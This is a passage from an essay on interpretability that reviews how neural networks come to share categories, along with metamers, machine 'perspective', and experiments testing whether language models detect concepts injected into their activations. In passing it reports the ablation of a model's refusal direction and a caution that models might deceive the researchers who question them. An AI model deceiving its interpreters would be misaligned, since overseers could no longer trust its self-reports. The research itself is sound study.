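The same few features are still present, but in new directions. Real layers also apply steps that aren't simple multiplication, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that the structure can persist through these too.

In a further test, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent input. Descriptions of the autoencoder's features then scored little better than guessing. The readable features in the random models therefore probably depend on regularities in the text rather than on lenient scoring.

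This undermines the argument that a readable feature must be learned because two networks share it. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that trained networks have learned nothing. They mention a study of chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suspect that text is unusual because a rare concept often goes with a rare word, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare. A shared feature is better evidence of learning if untrained networks of the same design lack it.

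### Same answers, different insides

Networks can also learn the same task but arrange its categories differently. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, compared many small networks that sorted faces or colours. The relations between face categories varied from one network to another and didn't necessarily match what people find similar. The networks that sorted colours were much more consistent, and their arrangement matched human judgements.

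One possible reason is that colours shade into one another. A network that has to separate blue from green must deal with the shades in between, which tends to make the two colours neighbours. To sort faces, a network may only have to keep the categories apart, and it can do that whichever ones end up side by side. Huh and colleagues' example of convergence on a perceptual layout also concerns colours, so colour may be an unusually favourable case. They found that language models arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, and that a similar arrangement can be recovered from which colours occur near each other in photographs.

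Townsend thinks the colour results support the philosopher Paul Churchland, who argued that a trained network's states are related to one another as the things they represent are. The face networks are harder to explain on this view. Either two networks that give every face the same label may still represent different things, or something other than these relations must determine what they represent.

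A more direct way to find out what a network treats alike is to make metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system processes as the same. To people, for example, a mixture of red and green light on a screen can look exactly like pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise pictures or sounds. They recorded a layer's activations for a natural input, then adjusted an artificial input until it produced nearly the same activations. The search resembles feature visualisation, but it tries to match a whole layer's activations instead of maximising one neuron's.

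When Feather and colleagues made metamers by matching a network's late layers, people often couldn't recognise them at all. Other networks often failed too, and the metamers they recognised tended to be the ones people recognised. If the cause were simply a difference between people and machines, other networks should have had less trouble. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences that other networks don't, and that its task doesn't require it to ignore. Changing the networks made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't remove the problem.

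Networks that converge on ordinary photographs can still differ on metamers. Two networks might place a picture of a hill near the same other pictures, while one of them also places a patch of noise beside it. A nearest-neighbour score would detect this only if the noise was among the test inputs. However, Freiesleben's worry about extrapolation applies to metamers too, since they are unlike anything in the training data.

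Kumar and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between behaviour and internal organisation in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied small networks that draw a picture by calculating the colour of each point from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people had repeatedly chosen pictures they liked and let a program vary the networks behind them. They trained other networks conventionally to draw the same pictures, including a skull. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network could open or close the skull's mouth. Similar changes in the conventionally trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

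The skulls were practically the same, so looking at them couldn't have revealed that the networks were organised differently. But these networks are tiny, and the conventional ones only had to draw a single picture, while the others descended from networks that had drawn a long series of pictures. By Huh and colleagues' reasoning, one would expect many different solutions when a network has only one task. The experiment shows that networks can produce the same output without the same organisation, but it doesn't show that large networks with many tasks differ as much.

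### A category found only once

None of the philosophical accounts of representation requires a category to appear in a second network. If open_nsfw were the only filter that responded to hills, its neuron s would still contribute to the score and carry the same information about Yahoo's pictures. Failure to recur in other networks removes one piece of evidence for a category but doesn't make it meaningless.

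Finding a category in only one network does not establish that it is the network's own, and finding it in several does not establish that it is borrowed. Two people who look out of the window and see rain have each seen it for themselves. A category found in only one network could also be an accident of training, much as Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled hardly any network but the one he attacked. AlphaZero's chess concepts would differ from such accidents even if no other program had them, because good moves win games regardless of which player finds them.

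A better candidate for a network's own way of sorting would be a group of ordinary photographs that one network places close together and other networks place far apart. Researchers could find such groups without a list of human concepts. They would then have to repeat the search on untrained networks, check that each grouping predicts something about new photographs, and change the relevant activations to see whether the network uses the grouping.

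## What would make a category part of the machine's perspective

Suppose researchers found a grouping of photographs that only one network makes, and confirmed that the network uses it. Whether the grouping was part of the network's own perspective would depend on what "perspective" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

In the weakest sense, a perspective is a distinctive way of sorting things. A vending machine's coin slot has one because it sorts coins by size and weight, so it may accept a foreign coin that a shopper could easily tell from a local one. Researchers could find evidence of this kind of perspective by identifying inputs that a network consistently sorts differently from people or other systems, then intervening to show that the difference affects its behaviour.

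A stronger sense of perspective also requires access, meaning that the system can use its way of sorting for other purposes and report on it. Unlike a coin slot, a cashier who rejects a coin can say that it was the wrong colour. People often have only partial access. English speakers can tell that "red big ball" sounds wrong, but few can state the rule. To show that a system has access, researchers have to change an internal state and see the report change with it. They also have to rule out other sources for the answer, such as the system's own earlier words.

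In the strongest sense, a perspective is a subjective point of view, and there is something it is like to have it. Sorting and reporting don't by themselves show that a network has such a perspective. Researchers would also need a theory of which systems have experiences, and evidence that the network meets the theory's conditions.

Open_nsfw may have a perspective in the weakest sense, since it uses the presence of a brook to judge whether a picture is decent, which few people would do. It can only output a score.

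### The bat and the classifier

Offert and Bell claimed that the human and machine perspectives cannot be reconciled, citing Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Nagel argued that we could know every fact about how a bat's brain works and still not know what navigating by echoes is like for the bat. Offert and Bell took from him the idea that every way of perceiving the world produces something extra that nobody can translate, and they applied it to networks that classify pictures.

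But Nagel assumed from the start that bats have experiences. Without that assumption, the facts about the brain would have nothing to leave out. Offert and Bell give no reason to think that an image classifier has experiences, and the phrase "perceptual approach" makes this easy to miss. If a perceptual approach includes experience, they have to show that a classifier has experiences. If it only means taking in information and responding to it, the coin slot has a perceptual approach too, and Nagel's argument gives no reason to expect anything untranslatable in that kind of approach.

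Even if classifiers had experiences, we might still be able to identify their categories. A zoologist can play recorded echoes to a bat and find out which moths it can tell from leaves, without knowing what an echo is like for the bat. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) also cites Nagel, but only as an analogy, and says its own argument is about representation.

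Offert and Bell also make an argument that doesn't depend on experience: people see an object as one connected thing, whereas a network spreads its aspects over many neurons and reuses those neurons for other objects. This may not distinguish networks from people, because brains also spread information about one object over many cells. It is also a difference in storage, and two systems can store information differently but have the same categories. In UC Santa Barbara's article, Offert said only that the two perspectives "might be" irreconcilable, which is easier to defend.

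### Whose perspective is it?

Offert also told UC Santa Barbara's reporter that visualisations reveal how a machine's builders see things and what they hoped to use it for. The machine could still have a perspective, just as children learn from their parents which animals count as pets and the distinction is still theirs.

The builders' purposes are only one influence, though. The neuron n in open_nsfw reflects Yahoo's aim of finding pornography. If Goh guessed right, the hills reflect which safe pictures Yahoo happened to have, and perhaps nobody there wanted a category for hills. One could separate these influences by labelling the same pictures for a different purpose, such as telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and training the same design again. Categories that disappeared would owe something to the original purpose, while any that remained would owe more to the photographs or the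 design.

In a later paper, *A sign that spells* (2024), Offert and Thao Phan call what CLIP does to pictures "semantic compression". An ordinary compression program might save space on a photograph of a tomato by using a short code for red. CLIP replaces the photograph with 512 numbers, which mean something only because they lie close to the numbers for other pictures of tomatoes. Offert and Phan think this process breaks down human concepts such as race and rebuilds them from what remains as "machinic" concepts that seem to have no history or politics.

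Their main example is DALL-E 2. Other researchers had found that when asked for a "CEO" or a "Director", it drew people who looked white and male 97 per cent of the time. On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a new technique that made the pictures more diverse. The same day, Andy Baio entered the unfinished request "a sign that spells". Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was simply adding such words to some users' requests.

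If Baio was right, only the requests sent to DALL-E 2 changed on that date, not how the model represented company directors. Someone comparing pictures from before and after might have thought the model itself had changed. So we need to know exactly what text a model received before we credit it with a perspective because of its pictures.

The example is weaker evidence for machinic concepts. A model that draws directors as white men reproduces a familiar human habit, and Offert and Phan call the result "all too human". To show that the model's category of race is new, they would need cases that the model sorts differently from people, and the signs don't provide any. A concept built from the remains of human ones should also be partly recognisable to people, which doesn't fit well with the idea that human and machine perspectives are irreconcilable.

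### Planting a thought

Barez and colleagues include self-interpreting models among six directions for interpretability research. Asking a language model about its internal states isn't enough, because it has learned from texts in which people describe their thoughts and can imitate those descriptions. To avoid this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known concept into the model and asked whether it noticed. The results first appeared in October 2025 in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), so the newest model he tested, Claude Opus 4.1, is now more than a year old.

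Lindsey used 50 ordinary words, such as "bread", "poetry" and "volcanoes". For each one, he recorded a layer's activations just before the model answered a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

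The order matters because a model steered towards bread soon starts talking about bread, and it could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness excludes such inferences. It requires the report to be accurate and to depend causally on the internal state, but not through the model's own output. The report must also come from a representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", and not just from a tendency to say "love". Lindsey calls his evidence for this last condition indirect.

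Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength, and it never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

To test whether the injections just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. To test whether it was saying yes to get a chance to talk about an injected concept, such as bread, he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still reported an injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. The explanation at the start helped a great deal, though. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two answers out of 50 suggested that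 it was aware of the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The injected state influenced the model's judgement about the word, so the model was using the state as well as reporting it.

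### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models notice that something is unusual without being able to tell what it is. They repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 ordinary nouns and two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. If the models could identify the content of an injection, their wrong guesses should at least be close to it. But "apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, and it was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent.

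Lederman and Mahowald also looked for changes that affected naming and detection differently. When they made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection rose by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in a later layer. Wrong guesses also came early, after about 12 words, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. They conclude that the model first detects an anomaly and only later produces the right word, while the injection is still influencing it.

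Someone who gives a favourite guess may still have partial knowledge, however. A person who half remembers a name may say "John" but still pick the right name from a list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information in a model's stored activations could distinguish the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that the model doesn't recognise as unusual.

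In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They found features that normally push the model towards "No" and become less active when an injection disturbs earlier layers. When they restored these features to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They tested naming separately by starting the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought. The same change reduced naming accuracy only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. This supports Lederman and Mahowald, because noticing and naming seem to depend on largely different parts of the network.

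Removing a direction that makes Gemma refuse requests had the opposite effect, as the last two rows of this table show. The figures for Qwen and Llama are the highest for any layer and leave out incoherent answers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Correctly named the concept | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |
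| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

(Thirty trials are not many. A model that gave false reports 10 per cent of the time would still give none in 30 trials about 4 per cent of the time.)

Part of the effect in Qwen may be a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether another model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one of the better layers, after an injection, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3 per cent of the time. It still answered yes more often about its own injected thoughts.

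Macar and colleagues have better evidence that agreement doesn't fully explain the reports, at least in Gemma. If the injections worked by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, an injection and its opposite couldn't both work. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected, subtracted one from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of the pairs, both injections led Gemma to report a thought.

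The ability seems to come from a late stage of training. Before Gemma's makers trained it to act as an assistant, its answer was yes about 40 per cent of the time, with or without an injection. In another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. So a model's ability to report on itself also depends partly on what its builders rewarded.

Nearly all these tests used ordinary human concepts. The exceptions are Lindsey's random directions and reversed concepts, whose meaning nobody knows. Random directions had to be much stronger before Claude Opus 4.1 detected them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no pattern and could not be marked right or wrong, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up.

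Lindsey doesn't try to say whether the models have experiences. Lederman and Mahowald mention higher-order thought theory, under which introspective access may be enough for conscious experience, but they take no position on whether their results show the right kind of access. If they do, and if the access is as empty of content as Lederman and Mahowald think, the model's thought would be something like "this is unusual", which would hardly be a point of view on a particular concept such as bread. The theory doesn't support attributing experience to Offert and Bell's classifier, because pixels pass through its layers once and nothing suggests that any part of it represents the network's own states.

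### Putting categories into words

Planted concepts show little about the states that a model produces by itself. Gurnee and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues describe, use a tool called the Jacobian lens to find patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. They call the set of these patterns J-space and regard it as a kind of global workspace, a term from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many processes can use it at once.

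J-space is a natural place to look for access because it contains states that can influence the model's output. But the lens identifies patterns by their effect on words, so it is best suited to content that words can express. It might detect a category that slightly increases the chances of "brook", "daylight" and "holiday", even though none of these words names the category, and it might miss one that affects only the rhythm of the sentences.

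Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim have proposed coining words for machine concepts. A language model turns each item in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, so adding a word means adding a list. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, give the example "machine good", for the model's own notion of a good answer. People could use the word when talking to the model, or ask the model what the word means. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues also imagine a talking chess program that introduces an idea called "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles suited to what the player already knows.

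A model's explanation of a new word could be as unreliable as its guesses about apples. One check would be to replace the word with the explanation and see whether the model behaves the same way. A model might pass this check with a synonym that makes no sense to people. This would show that the two words have the same effect on the model, but their meaning could still be ordinary. For example, DALL-E 2 drew birds when given "uccoisegeljaros", which is in no dictionary. Kim and colleagues add that learning about a model by talking to it depends on its cooperation, so they recommend other methods where a model might be deceptive.

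### Categories with no human counterpart

Cappelen and Dever argued that an AI system's states could have content that no human words express. Pierucci and colleagues want to look for such content in language models. They distinguish it from other ways of being alien. A machine might be far more capable than people, or have different goals. It might also have alien ideas, which people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. None of this requires a category that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues use the name "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. If M is everything the model represents and uses, and H is the part that people can relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are

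X = M − H

The argument that X could contain something relies on counting. Three neurons that are each either on or off have eight possible states, and there are 2⁸, or 256, possible sets of those states. An idealised network with infinitely many states has more such sets than there are finite descriptions in any language, so some sets have no finite description.

The same is true of the mercury in a thermometer, if its height can vary continuously. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these groupings are not representations, and that only experiments can show whether a network uses any that people can't describe. A real network's weights are a finite list of numbers with limited precision, so they are a finite description of every category it computes, though that description may be far too long for anyone to understand.

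Pierucci and colleagues propose three signs of a xeno-representation: researchers can find the same structure repeatedly, changing it changes what the model does, and attempts to interpret it keep failing or disagreeing. But a neuron that responds to both hills and umbrellas could show all three signs even though it only combines two familiar categories. It responds reliably, the network uses it, and one person might label it "hills" and another "umbrellas". Pierucci and colleagues give more weight to structures that several independent methods recover, which would help if one of the methods separated the hills from the umbrellas.

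Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. One is the point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove about themselves. They acknowledge that a latent space has a point halfway between any two others, so its existence means nothing unless the model does something systematic there. In a better example, one feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that doesn't end as expected, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Broken expectation" roughly describes all three, but the model's category might be more precise.

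Where the feature in that example belongs depends on what counts as an "adequate" description. It belongs in H if a rough description is enough. If the description must be exact, X would also include the part of Gemma that responds to something like "b near the start", and probably most parts of most networks. A category could move from X to H as people studied it, because someone who had seen enough examples might learn to recognise new ones.

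Kim and colleagues set a much lower standard, under which "machine good" needs to differ only slightly from the human word "good". Researchers could show the difference by finding answers that a model prefers and people don't. Kim and colleagues also hope that people will learn the more advanced concepts, as grandmasters may have learned some of AlphaZero's. Finding many such machine concepts would support the idea that models sort things in a distinctive way, but it would give little reason to expect categories that people can't grasp.

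Pierucci and colleagues say that interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts because their methods look for them. They compare this to Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen aliens. The point is fair, since many methods start from a list of human labels. But Feather and colleagues made metamers without such a list, and these revealed groupings that people don't share, though only for artificial inputs.

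The tests of access have a similar bias, because they require the model to name the category. A model might have access to a strange category and fail the test only because its vocabulary comes from people. Researchers could instead inject a direction that nobody can name and show the model four passages, one of which normally activates that direction strongly. They would then ask which passage is most like the injected thought. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The injection might just draw the model towards the matching passage, so in half the trials the researchers should ask which passage is least like the thought. A model that was only drawn to the matching passage would choose it in both kinds of trial.
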